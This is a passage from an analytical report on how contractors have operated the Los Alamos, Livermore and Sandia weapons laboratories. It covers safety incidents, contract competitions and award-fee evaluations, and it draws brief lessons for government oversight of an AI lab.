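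The department's accident investigators blamed Los Alamos National Security for not applying the controls in its own waste permit, and the federal field offices for not making sure that it did. According to the announcement carried by CBRNE Central, the government then cited Los Alamos National Security for breaking nuclear safety rules, and also cited Nuclear Waste Partnership, which ran the repository. The NNSA also withheld most of Los Alamos National Security's fee for the year.

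This accident is the strongest evidence in the company's record that it was a bad operator. This kind of waste is dangerous under any operator, but the specialists knew how to handle it. The company recorded their advice incorrectly and didn't notice the mistake for more than a year. In its defense, it was working to a deadline with the state, and most of the waste had accumulated while the university ran the lab.

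### Triad, since 2018

Triad took over as the government was preparing to make plutonium pits again. A pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage, made by casting and machining plutonium. In October 2024, Los Alamos produced its first new stockpile-quality pit in more than a decade. Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives* quotes the director as saying the laboratory "exceeded all" its objectives. The plutonium facility began moving to round-the-clock operation in April 2025, according to Defense Daily.

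In September 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) opened an investigation into a series of incidents between August 2023 and June 2025 in which radioactive material contaminated workers in the area around the plutonium facility.

Two warnings followed in July 2026. The first concerned plutonium-238, an isotope whose heat can power spacecraft. In May 2024, workers in another building had found some of it outside its sealed capsule, and it had contaminated people (Department of Energy, 2026). The strictness of a building's safety rules depends partly on how much radioactive material it holds, but a laboratory may exclude sealed capsules from that total. The Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026) criticizes Triad's process for deciding which capsules to exclude.

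The other warning, from the Department of Energy (2026), was about a worker injured in August 2025 while a crew removed bags of gravel from a roof. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also began investigating an electrical explosion, or arc flash, that had injured someone at a well in February. Neither accident had much to do with nuclear weapons, so the mission's special hazards can't explain them, although any site with thousands of workers will have some injuries of this kind.

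The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites but cannot fine anyone. Its inspectors at Los Alamos publish weekly reports. The board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) describes workers finding plutonium fragments under a cutting tool. Two months earlier, a container had suddenly lost pressure while they were cutting it open, and the escaping gas had blown the fragments there. In April, a torn waste bag spread contamination along a corridor, according to the board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026).

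The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that in May workers sealed off a ventilation duct without telling the operations center. The duct was part of the barrier that keeps plutonium inside the building, so the staff should have taken special precautions immediately. They discovered the omission the next day and declared a violation of the safety requirements. In June, during a test with nonnuclear material, a fire broke out inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through gloves. Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reported in late July that the laboratory had not yet explained the cause.

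None of these incidents is comparable to the drum accident, and the staff found and reported the duct mistake themselves. The condition of the building may matter more. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (October 2025) examined Triad's draft analysis of what could go wrong in the facility and what would prevent it. The board thought the analysis had gaps, and it was also concerned about delays in upgrading the safety systems.

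Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium “Pit” Bomb Core Production Over Safety* (2025), a campaign group's press release, blames the delays on the laboratory's priorities. But the passage it quotes from the review attributes them to "inconsistent funding and other reasons", and Congress and the NNSA decide the funding. The NNSA's field office approved a revised safety document, with conditions, in February 2026, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026).

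### Whether the operator made the difference

The public record doesn't allow a comparison of incident rates under each operator. The counts of 81 and 98 both come from the university's last years. GAO also counted 57 security incidents in the years before 2008 and put 37 of them in the most serious class, but that total includes incidents from before and after the change of operator. Even a complete series would be hard to interpret, because the department has revised its reporting rules several times, and the amount of plutonium work fell during the pause and rose again with pit production. A more honest staff would also report more incidents.

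The kinds of failure are easier to compare, and many recurred. Plutonium contaminated workers in 2003 under the university and in 2024 under Triad. Electrical accidents nearly killed subcontractors in 2003, badly burned a worker in 2015 under Los Alamos National Security, and injured another person in 2026. Under all three operators, staff failed to follow procedures or to tell the right people.

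The big public scandals over lost disks and drives largely stopped after 2006, so security looks like an exception. The new operator may deserve some credit, but the laboratory also had far fewer disks and drives to lose. It held more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media in late 2003, about 20,000 by the end of the shutdown and about 4,300 by 2008. Most of this reduction took place under the university. Scandals are also an unreliable measure of security, since a laboratory could lose secrets without the public or even its own managers knowing.

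Other sites had similar trouble under other operators. The Department of Energy's *Notices of Violation*, a list of formal citations, includes one in April 2020 to the operator of the Y-12 plant in Tennessee for weak controls against accidental chain reactions. In November 2020 the department cited a company in Idaho after pressure built up in a waste drum, two days after it had cited Triad over a serious injury. These cases support the idea that the work is hazardous under any operator, but Los Alamos may still have been worse than the other sites, as the NNSA's own site manager thought in 2005.

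The laboratory's culture may explain the failures better than its operator or its mission does. A new operator replaces some senior managers, but thousands of employees keep the habits they already had. If those habits caused the failures, the failures would continue under a new operator, while other laboratories doing equally dangerous work might be safer. The evidence is mostly the opinion of people who worked at the laboratory or supervised it, and none of it compares attitudes before and after the operator changed in 2006 or 2018.

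The sponsor, the Energy Department, also stayed the same throughout. Official inquiries blamed it as well as the operator after both the Lee affair and the drum accident. In February 2026, New Mexico's environment department (NMED, 2026) fined the Energy Department about $9.8 million over chromium in the groundwater at Los Alamos, pollution that dates from decades before Triad existed.

Outside scrutiny has meanwhile weakened. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that only one of the safety board's five seats was filled after October 18, 2025. The board has since complained that it is being denied access to information or facilities just as production is increasing. If that continues, a fall in published incidents under Triad could mean either that the laboratory has become safer or that fewer people can see what goes wrong.

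## The competitions to run Los Alamos and Livermore, 2005 to 2007

A government that dislikes how a contractor runs a laboratory can, in theory, replace the contractor. That threat should make the contractor more careful, and a government that hired a company to run an AI lab would have to rely on the same threat. Los Alamos and Livermore are the best test of whether it works, because the University of California ran both for decades without competition and then had to bid for both within two years.

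In 2003, the Energy Department responded to the scandals at Los Alamos by opening the next contract there to bids. Congress passed a broader bidding requirement the same year. It covered the three laboratories that the University of California managed (Los Alamos, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley), as well as Argonne and Ames, according to *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007), written for the university's faculty. The Berkeley competition came first, and the university kept the laboratory with only minor changes to the contract. The university's leaders then took months to decide whether to bid for Los Alamos.

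### What the government offered

The department had been paying the university about $8 million a year to run Los Alamos. For the competition, it offered up to $79 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract*. NNSA officials later told the National Research Council that they had needed a much higher fee to attract industrial bidders.

Press accounts put the contract's total value at between $512 million and $558 million. The signed contract, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), sets maximum annual fees that add up to $498.7 million over seven years and four months. Adding $11.8 million for the handover and $1.8 million in fees for the first few months of work for other customers gives about $512 million. The higher press figure probably includes fees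 for other customers' work in later years, which would have added roughly $46 million if the volume had stayed the same. So the best figure for what the operator could earn from the NNSA's own work is just under $500 million, if its evaluations were perfect.

The operator could earn at most $73.3 million a year from that work in each of the first three full years, and the maximum fell to $59.5 million by the last year. It was guaranteed 30 percent of the fee and had to earn the rest through its yearly evaluation. The contract ran to September 2013, and good performance could extend it by up to 13 years, called the award term.

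The operator put little of its own money at risk in return. Eklund and Oakley explain that it could draw on a government account every day to pay its bills, so its parent organizations needed to supply little capital. They describe the remaining risk, mainly from fines and fee reductions, as modest. But only the government could now end the contract early, whereas the university's older contracts had let it withdraw from a laboratory on 12 or 18 months' notice.

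Some terms made the operator easier to replace. The NNSA required each bidder to set up a separate company that would only run the laboratory. If the operator brought in its parent companies' business software, the data had to be easy to transfer to a successor, and the government got a license for later operators to keep using the software.

### The contest for Los Alamos

The university teamed up with Bechtel, an engineering and construction firm, and two smaller industrial partners, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. Their main rival was a partnership between the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin, which already ran Sandia. A coalition of antinuclear groups also announced a bid.

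The university's supporters argued that completely new management would be risky and that Bechtel would supply the management and security skills the university lacked. Lockheed's candidate for director, the former Sandia director C. Paul Robinson, said Los Alamos was "down on its back" and needed leadership. Critics of Lockheed doubted that scientists employed by a weapons manufacturer would feel free to give unwelcome technical advice. Robinson replied that Lockheed's leaders had repeatedly told Sandia's managers never to put the company's interests ahead of the nation's. His answer was reasonable, but it is weak evidence because it relies on the company's assurance about its own conflict of interest.

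A board of officials chaired by Tyler Przybylek, a former general counsel of the NNSA, reviewed the proposals for five months. Tom D'Agostino, an NNSA official who was not a political appointee, made the final decision. The department had said it would judge the proposals on their merits and consider the bidders' past performance. The bidders were new companies with no staff, assets or experience of their own, so in practice the department judged the past performance of their parent organizations.

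In December 2005 D'Agostino chose the university and Bechtel. According to Government Executive's *University of California keeps contract to manage Los Alamos*, he said their proposal would combine the academic and business abilities of the parent organizations. He would not say how security would change, because of restrictions on disclosing a proposal's contents. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the university's record had counted against it.

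The energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, called the winner "a new team", but the head of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, predicted that the "era of chaos" would continue. Chris Mechels, a former Los Alamos employee, had warned that the old problems were much more likely to remain if the university won. Many of them did remain, but this doesn't show that the department chose badly, because Lockheed would have inherited the same buildings, waste and staff, and might have had much the same accidents.

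### Almost the same team wins Livermore

The second competition produced less change than the first. In 2007 the department awarded the Livermore contract to the university, Bechtel and the same two industrial partners, with Battelle as a subcontractor that shared in the profits. Dawson (2007), in *LLNL contract*, says the contract was worth $45.5 million a year for seven years and could be extended by up to 13 more. He mentions only one other bidder, a team led by the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. George Miller, who had been running Livermore for the university, stayed on as director.

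An official told Dawson that the university would be the lead partner at Los Alamos and Bechtel at Livermore, but the companies' rules suggest this difference was small. At both companies, the university and Bechtel each appointed three of the six voting board members, and a university appointee chaired the board and could break most ties. The university nominated the laboratory director and the senior science managers, while Bechtel and its industrial partners nominated the deputy director and most of the managers for business and operations. The boards also had independent members, preferably people of national stature, who could only advise.

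The university had therefore lost its monopoly but kept the most important post at both laboratories. Michael Anastasio, the first director of Los Alamos under the new company, had worked at Livermore for 25 years and had been its director. The government gained industrial managers for the work that the university had done badly. This was a sensible response to the scandals, which were mostly about security, safety and money rather than science.

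### What it cost the laboratories

About 18,000 university employees went to work for the two new companies, and many believed the new contracts had left them worse off. The laboratories also became more expensive to run. The higher fee came out of their budgets, and the operator of Los Alamos had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, from which the university had been exempt as a public body. The government also had to contribute $30 million to the employee pension fund at each laboratory.

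The National Research Council put the effect on the laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year, but it had trouble fairly comparing costs before and after the change. At Livermore, Miller estimated that overhead had risen by $130 million a year, while the Council estimated $70 million. The increase was equivalent to between 6 and 11 percent of the $1.15 billion Livermore received from the department for work involving science and engineering in fiscal year 2010.

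The fee accounted for only about $35 million of the increase at Livermore in 2011, and the Council doubted it was the main cause of the laboratories' financial troubles, though staff often blamed it. For taxpayers, pension savings offset some of the extra cost. The department's Livermore office said the government was saving a significant amount because it now paid less into the university's pension system. The laboratory didn't receive those savings, so it still had less to spend on research.

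Livermore cut its staff after the new company took over. The cuts may well be connected to the higher overhead, but the Council does not establish this. Both the cuts and the uncertainty of the competition hurt morale. A senior manager at Livermore estimated that turnover peaked at about 5 percent a year after the transition and the layoffs, and then fell. A senior scientist at Los Alamos put its recent rate at about 4 percent. These rates are low, so the scientists do not seem to have left in large numbers because of their new employer.

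### Whether the new contracts hurt the science

Many scientists feared that managers would start to run the laboratories to earn the fee. A committee of the National Research Council, which Congress relies on for technical advice, visited the three weapons laboratories and spoke with dozens of scientists and engineers. It repeatedly asked for examples of the fee distorting a decision about research, and nobody provided one. The committee concluded that the contracts had left less money for science, but found no evidence that managers had biased the science to earn the fee.

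The committee found serious problems, such as growing paperwork and declining trust between the laboratories and the NNSA. But Sandia had these problems too, and it had kept the same operator since 1993, so the committee concluded that the new contracts were not to blame. This is a good argument, because Sandia is a rough control group. It also applies to some of the complaints about recruitment. A senior recruiter at Sandia said a job posting that might once have drawn 40 applicants now drew 10 or 12, and a new contract at Los Alamos could hardly have caused that.

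The evidence on research quality is weaker. The committee heard testimony that Los Alamos had more postdoctoral researchers than ever and that their publications were improving, but this came from a scientist at the laboratory. The committee also relied on long discussions with the three laboratory directors, who convinced it that they were managing in the public interest. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore may have been sincere, but they were not neutral witnesses, because each was also president of the company that earned the fee.

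The committee was also writing only a few years after the change. It warned that science could deteriorate over time if the fee became too high or if the standards for earning it discouraged experiments. The safest conclusion is that the new contracts made research more expensive and staff less happy, but did no damage to the quality of research that the committee could detect.

### The operator of Los Alamos loses its contract

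Los Alamos National Security could have run the laboratory until September 2026. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) reports that the NNSA let the contract expire in 2017 because of three years of unsatisfactory ratings, which followed lapses that included the mishandled waste drum. The agency then extended the contract for a year because it was still choosing a new operator for Sandia, and extended it again to allow four months for the handover. Triad took over in November 2018, nearly five years after the drum burst.

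The company's loss of the Los Alamos contract is the best evidence that competition can discipline an operator. An operator that ignores a yearly fee cut still has good reason to fear losing the contract, because far more money is at stake. The contract allowed a fee of up to 3 percent of the laboratory's estimated costs during the award term. At Los Alamos's 2018 budget, that was about $54 million a year, so the company's owners lost the chance to earn more than $400 million over the remaining eight years. By comparison, the university's fee cut after the 2004 shutdown was less than $6 million.

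However, the penalty did not fall equally on the owners, who split up for the new competition. The university joined Texas A&M and Battelle in Triad, Bechtel bid with Purdue University, and BWX Technologies reportedly bid with the engineering firm Jacobs. A team that included the University of Texas was also believed to have bid. Triad won, so the university kept a role in running the lab, even though it had nominated the director and chaired the board of the company that had just lost the contract. There is a case for this outcome, since Bechtel and its partners chose the managers for some operations, presumably including waste handling. But the government had brought in those companies to fix the university's weaknesses.

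The competition of 2018 did lower the price. Triad's contract, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), allows a much smaller fee than the 2005 contract did for about the same amount of work:

| | Los Alamos National Security, first full year | Triad, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the NNSA's work | $1,759 million | $1,796 million |
| Fixed fee | $22.0 million | $18.0 million |
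| Maximum performance fee | $51.3 million | $22.9 million |
| Maximum total fee | $73.3 million | $40.8 million |
| Total fee as a share of cost | 4.2% | 2.3% |

The fee may have fallen because more teams bid, or because the NNSA decided to offer less. Several serious teams were willing to run Los Alamos for little more than half of the 2005 fee, which suggests that the government offered more than it needed to in the first competition. The drawback is that Triad has less to lose from a poor evaluation, because the part of the fee that depends on performance fell by more than half.

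Triad's contract also includes terms meant to fix problems that a change of owners cannot. If Triad removes or replaces a key manager in the first three years without permission, it must give up three years of that person's pay. This makes it harder for a bidder to win with an impressive team and then move them elsewhere. Another clause is headed "Organizational Culture Change".

### Where the two contracts stand

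Triad's contract ran for five years, with five one-year extensions that the government could grant if it was satisfied. By September 2023 the NNSA had granted all five. They keep Triad at Los Alamos until the end of October 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. Because the NNSA committed to all five years before the first had begun, it could no longer use each renewal as a reward. It can still terminate the contract, but that is much more drastic than declining to renew it.

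Livermore has never had a second competition. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition* (2024) set out a plan to extend the company's contract to September 2032 without taking other bids. That summer, the laboratory's director said she was negotiating a five-year extension, according to Defense Daily's *LLNL Director Says It Is Negotiating Five-Year Extension To NNSA Contract* (2024).

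It is unclear from public sources when the Livermore contract ends. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), an official list from July, still gave an end date of September 30, 2026. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, gives a possible end date of September 2031, which would fit a five-year extension. The official list may have been out of date, or it may have omitted an extension that had not yet begun. The same company is probably still running Livermore and will probably do so until at least 2031.

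The owners of Livermore's contractor have hardly changed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) lists the University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Amentum, another government contractor. A university appointee still chairs the board.

### What a new operator can change

Replacing an operator costs little compared with running a laboratory. The government budgeted $11.8 million for the handover of Los Alamos in 2006 and $12.4 million in 2018, each less than 1 percent of the laboratory's annual spending. The handovers needed so little money because the government owned the site and the equipment and most of the staff stayed, so the new operator didn't have to build another laboratory.

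But keeping the staff also limits what a new operator can accomplish, as the later accidents at Los Alamos suggest. The university has been part of every operator of both laboratories. A complete outsider might have done better, or might have lost many of the scientists who valued their connection with the university.

The government also has to be willing to use the threat. It held competitions for Los Alamos in 2005 and 2018, when the laboratory's failures had become embarrassing, but it has extended the Livermore contract without one. It has done the same at Sandia, where Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that the current operator could stay until April 2037. Extensions may be wise when a laboratory is performing well, since a competition unsettles staff and takes up managers' time. But they also leave a moderately bad operator with little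 to fear from rival bidders for years, so the NNSA has to rely on the yearly fee to keep it in line.

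## Award fees and yearly grades as a means of control

The award fee, which depends on the sponsor's yearly evaluation, gives the government a way to punish bad management without replacing the operator.

### The yearly cycle

The cycle follows the federal fiscal year, which begins in October. Shortly beforehand, the NNSA issues an evaluation plan listing the goals it will judge the operator by. NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024), the plan for Los Alamos, is dated mid-September. Some of that year's goals were concrete, such as running the plutonium facility around the clock four days a week. Others, such as "Work as a team across the Nuclear Security Enterprise", left a lot to the graders' judgment.

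According to NNSA's *FY 2026 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Livermore, officials give the operator feedback twice a year, based on inspections, audits and the operator's own monitoring. After the year ends, the operator submits a self-assessment. The field office and headquarters then contribute to an evaluation report, and a senior official decides the fee.

Each goal gets one of five ratings, and federal purchasing rules tie each rating to a range of payments. Excellent earns 91 to 100 percent of the fee, Very Good 76 to 90, Good 51 to 75, Satisfactory at most 50, and Unsatisfactory nothing. In NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Los Alamos, Triad received these grades for the year to September 2025:

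| Goal | Fee at risk | Rating | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $10.0 million | Very Good | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | Excellent | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | Excellent | 98% |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.3 million | Very Good | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | Good | 75% |
| Leadership | $4.3 million | Excellent | 93% |
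| Overall | $28.5 million | Very Good | 89% |

Triad lost about $3.3 million in total, including just over $1 million for construction. The NNSA found that many high-priority construction projects were late and over budget, and complained of "a lack of urgency", but it still gave Triad the highest score that a Good rating allows.

The weapons grade was also generous in places. Triad carried out only five of the ten experiments planned at a facility that x-rays mock weapons, which the NNSA attributed partly to a lack of resources to make the test articles. The grade may still have been reasonable, because Triad also delivered its first stockpile-quality plutonium pit almost three months early.

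The Office of Science gives its ten laboratories letter grades on eight goals, and a B+ means the laboratory met expectations. The science grades determine how much of the fee the operator can earn, and poor grades for operations, such as safety, can then reduce that amount. The NNSA normally calculates the fee for each goal separately, so a bad safety grade does not reduce the fee for good science.

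In practice, the letter grades have made little financial difference. In fiscal year 2014, all ten Office of Science operators earned between 91 and 94 percent of their award fee, and seven earned 94 percent, according to figures that Glauthier and colleagues collected.

The NNSA's latest grades are just as close together. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports 89 percent for Los Alamos, 91 for Livermore, and 92 for Sandia and four other sites. But at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the operator earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in fees tied to clearly defined milestones. This is one operator with a troubled construction project, but the contrast suggests that officials may be more lenient when they have discretion.

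### How much money is at stake

In 2014 the available fee averaged 1.76 percent of a laboratory's budget from the Energy Department, according to Glauthier and colleagues. It was 1.56 percent at Sandia ($28.1 million), 3.83 percent at Livermore ($45.9 million) and 3.17 percent at Los Alamos ($63.4 million). The fee at Los Alamos was larger than the fees at all ten Office of Science laboratories combined.

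The commission calls these sums award fees, but they include fixed fees that an operator normally receives regardless of its grades. At Sandia, only $9.8 million, about half a percent of the budget, depended on the evaluation.

At Los Alamos, the fee at risk has since fallen from $40 million to $28.5 million because Triad's contract is less generous than its predecessor's. Livermore's operator has not had to compete again, and its maximum fee has risen slightly, but by less than inflation. *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, puts the operator's 2025 fee at about $46.6 million out of a possible $51.1 million.

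### The penalty of 2014

In an ordinary year, Los Alamos National Security kept most of its fee. NNSA (2008) announced that the company had earned nearly 88 percent of its fee for that year, but that figure apparently included the guaranteed part. The company had earned $41.5 million of the $51.3 million at risk, or 81 percent, along with a one-year contract extension.

NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) covered the year in which the waste drum burst. It rated the company's operations Unsatisfactory, its science and leadership only Satisfactory, and both its weapons work and its other national security work Very Good. On these grades alone, the company would have kept about two-thirds of its maximum fee.

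But the contract also had a separate penalty for serious failures. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014) quotes the government's finding of a "First Degree" failure, which in this case meant damage or cleanup costs above $2.5 million. The NNSA used this finding to withhold the performance fee that the company had just earned, along with its fixed fee. Jacobson (2015), in *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*, gives most of the figures:

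| Los Alamos, 2014 | Available | After grading | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $17.1 million | $17.1 million | $0 |
| Performance fee | $40.0 million | $18.2 million | $0 |
| Fee for other agencies' work | $6.3 million | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Total | $63.4 million | $41.6 million | $6.3 million |

The company therefore lost $57 million, which was 90 percent of its possible fee and equal to about 2.9 percent of the laboratory's budget from the department. The repository's recovery and the settlement with New Mexico cost the government about $380 million, not counting the new ventilation system, so the lost fee was about 15 percent of that amount. A fee of this size can't compensate the government for a serious accident. It might still deter one, because an operator presumably cares more about its own losses than about the government's.

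The company also failed to earn a one-year extension and lost one it had earned earlier. According to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015), its contract would now end in October 2017. The maximum fee for the extra years was roughly $54 million a year, so the two lost years could have been worth nearly twice as much as the fee cut. The company actually lost less, because it stayed until late 2018.

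The NNSA had been much more lenient two years before. The company scored 68 percent for 2012, below the 80 percent it needed for an extension, but the official who decided the fee waived the requirement, and the company got the extension and some additional fee. Nuclear Watch New Mexico learned of the waiver after suing for the full evaluation, and Congress then required the NNSA to report any other waivers. An operator that had received such a waiver could reasonably doubt that a bad grade would lead to a large penalty.

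### What the grades miss

Under the purchasing rules, an award-fee plan should link its criteria to cost, schedule and technical performance. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that the Energy Department's evaluations contained less information about cost than about technical and administrative performance. The cost information was often too vague to help officials decide whether to extend a contract.

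The latest evaluation of Los Alamos has a similar weakness. In the published version, NNSA officials describe cost overruns on several construction projects but don't say how large any of them were, so a reader can't tell whether losing $1 million of fee was a heavy penalty or a trivial one.

Even when an evaluation gives costs, the result depends on the baseline. Los Alamos finished a security upgrade in 2014 for less than its revised estimate of $244.2 million, but only after postponing $750,000 of the work. Jacobson reported that the project had still exceeded its original budget of $221.2 million.

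Officials also rely on information from the operator, which has an interest in a good grade. Each laboratory has a contractor assurance system, in which the operator monitors its own performance and shares the results with the government. Glauthier and colleagues cite a 2015 Government Accountability Office finding that the NNSA had no complete policy for using this information, so its field offices used it inconsistently.

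The risk became obvious in July 2012, when three elderly protesters broke into a highly secure area of the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. In the previous evaluation, the plant's operator had rated its own security management "excellent" and physical security "good". According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the NNSA had accepted those ratings and paid the fee.

### Arguments over the award fee

Glauthier and colleagues thought that award fees might suit some production work but were a poor way to motivate research. They argued that a large fee encourages people to see laboratory managers as profit-seeking contractors rather than partners. They also blamed the evaluation process for making managers concentrate on complying with a list of requirements.

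In the 2014 evaluation of Los Alamos, NNSA officials credited the laboratory with completing all 127 of its second-level weapons milestones, even though its plutonium facility was largely shut that year. They had renegotiated a plutonium milestone that the laboratory could no longer meet. The change may have been sensible, but a perfect score isn't very informative when officials can adjust the targets.

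The financial incentive for research is also very weak. Triad lost about $57,000 by scoring 98 percent for science in 2025 instead of 100, probably less than the cost of employing one scientist for a year. With so little money at stake, the fee is also unlikely to harm research decisions much, and the National Research Council failed to find any examples of such harm. The paperwork and the damage to trust are stronger objections to the fee.

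The main argument for the award fee is that it gives the government a visible penalty short of termination. Before the 2014 decision, *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (Project On Government Oversight and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2014) asked the energy secretary to cut the incentive fee by at least half. The NNSA made a deeper cut, and Nuclear Watch praised it for holding a contractor accountable. Without a fee to withhold, the NNSA would have had to choose between a reprimand and a much more disruptive change of operator.

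Livermore offers some evidence that milder penalties can work. The NNSA's *FY 2013 Fee Determining Official Letter* gave the company 40 percent for leadership, which cost it about $1.7 million, and refused it an award term. The NNSA also deducted $365,000 for an acid splash. The laboratory's director left, and a year later the NNSA praised his replacement, paid 87 percent of the fee at risk and granted an award term.

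If the evaluation did influence the company, the lost contract year and the embarrassment probably mattered more than the money, which was small. The NNSA might also have obtained a new director without the evaluation. Part of the NNSA's praise was for "better alignment" with its own priorities. A sponsor that grades leadership this way could reward managers for agreeing with it, even though it depends on the laboratory for independent technical advice.

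### Fixed fees and longer contracts

Glauthier and colleagues recommended replacing award fees with a fixed fee at a competitive rate. The fee would still have to cover the operator's risks and the costs the government does not reimburse, such as some salaries and scholarships. They also wanted the department to use a wider range of rewards and penalties, but did not set out a detailed replacement for the award fee.

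The commission's example was NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which changed from an incentive fee to a fixed one in about 2009. Staff there told the commission that the change had reduced bureaucracy. The laboratory's main incentive is now that good work brings more research money from NASA and poor work brings less. However, the laboratory's director, Charles Elachi, sat on the commission, and the report does not compare the laboratory's performance before and after the change.

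That incentive would also be harder to use at a weapons laboratory. NASA can give its next mission to someone else, but the NNSA can't easily move plutonium work away from Los Alamos when it is unhappy with the operator. Cutting the laboratory's budget would hurt the program as well as the company.

The government could still impose financial penalties under a fixed fee, since the NNSA withheld the fixed fee too at Los Alamos in 2014. A contract could therefore drop the yearly grades and keep a penalty for serious failures. The government would lose its power to punish ordinary bad management, but it has rarely used that power to take more than a small part of the fee.

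In 2022 an internal NNSA panel proposed changing the fee and the length of the contracts. Its six members drew on about 250 interviews with current and former leaders, according to *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022). They concluded that yearly award fees can set a company's financial interests against national security, though they acknowledged that the fees had attracted more bidders. They also questioned the value of the contractor-operated model if it did not save much money and the parent companies contributed little.

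The panel wanted to end award fees and give each operator a five-year contract, with five-year extensions for good performance. Recent contracts had combined a five-year base with options of one or two years. An operator would then have more time to work on problems that take longer than a year to fix, and would still have a lot to lose at the end of each term. But the plan works only if the government is willing to refuse an extension. If the NNSA extended contracts almost automatically, an operator would face less pressure than it does now.

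In October 2022, Jill Hruby, who then led the NNSA, had not yet decided whether to adopt any of the panel's 18 recommendations. The agency has since carried out at least one. In the 2025 evaluation of Los Alamos, NNSA officials credited a purchasing reform from the panel's initiative with saving days or weeks.

However, the NNSA has kept the award fee, which was still in its fiscal year 2026 plan for Livermore. Contract terms have moved closer to the panel's proposal, with five more years for Triad and up to ten for the operator of Sandia.

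## Sandia under AT and T, Lockheed Martin and Honeywell

Sandia National Laboratories designs the nonnuclear parts of nuclear weapons, such as the electronics that arm and fire them. The University of California ran it at first, as a division of Los Alamos. AT&T ran it without a fee from 1949 to 1993. Martin Marietta, which became Lockheed Martin, then ran it for a fee until 2017, when Honeywell took over.

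### AT&T, 1949 to 1993

By 1948 Sandia was becoming a weapons factory as well as a laboratory, and the university wanted to give it up. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, turned to AT&T. The telephone company owned Bell Laboratories, a leading industrial research laboratory, and Western Electric, which made its equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* attributes the choice to this combination of research and manufacturing.

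In May 1949 President Truman wrote to Leroy Wilson, the head of AT&T, and called running Sandia a chance to perform an exceptional service "in the national interest" (Truman, 1949). When the commission's chairman visited two weeks later, Wilson brought up the government's antitrust suit against AT&T. According to Sandia Lab News (2019), the laboratory's own newspaper, he also worried about how much defense work AT&T already had, and he said he would prefer to take no profit or fee.

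AT&T's motives are therefore hard to separate. Public service was presumably one of them, but a company facing an antitrust suit also had reason to do the government a favor and to avoid seeming to profit from the bomb. The government settled the suit in 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric, though this doesn't show that running Sandia led to lenient treatment. Still, AT&T may have sacrificed less by forgoing a fee than it seems. It also received nonexclusive rights to the technology Sandia developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*.

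The contract took effect in November 1949, and 1,700 university employees moved to Sandia Corporation, a new subsidiary of Western Electric. The government reimbursed all the company's expenses and left most decisions to it. The arrangement was still in place almost forty years later, when *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, called it unique.

AT&T mainly contributed managers and working methods. Morgan Sparks, for example, who ran Sandia from 1972 to 1981, had helped develop the transistor at Bell Laboratories. AT&T knew how to turn research into equipment that worked reliably for decades, and a weapon's electronics must be similarly reliable. Sandia National Laboratories' *GOCO Heritage*, a page that promotes contractor operation, quotes a government advisory board's conclusion in July 1992 that this model had been "a major factor" in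 keeping good scientists at the laboratories. The board's opinion doesn't separate AT&T's contribution from that of contractor operation in general.

By then AT&T had decided to leave. Sandia Lab News' *AT&T's Departure* (1992) reports that the company announced on May 5, 1992, that it would not seek to renew its contract, which had more than a year to run. The Los Angeles Times noted that the government had been taking a more direct role in overseeing the laboratories. AT&T had also stopped being a regulated monopoly in 1984, and once it had competitors, lending good managers to the government for free was probably harder to justify.

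The main weakness of the no-fee arrangement was that AT&T had no fee to lose if it did badly, and the government had little to offer when the company lost interest.

### Martin Marietta and Lockheed Martin, 1993 to 2017

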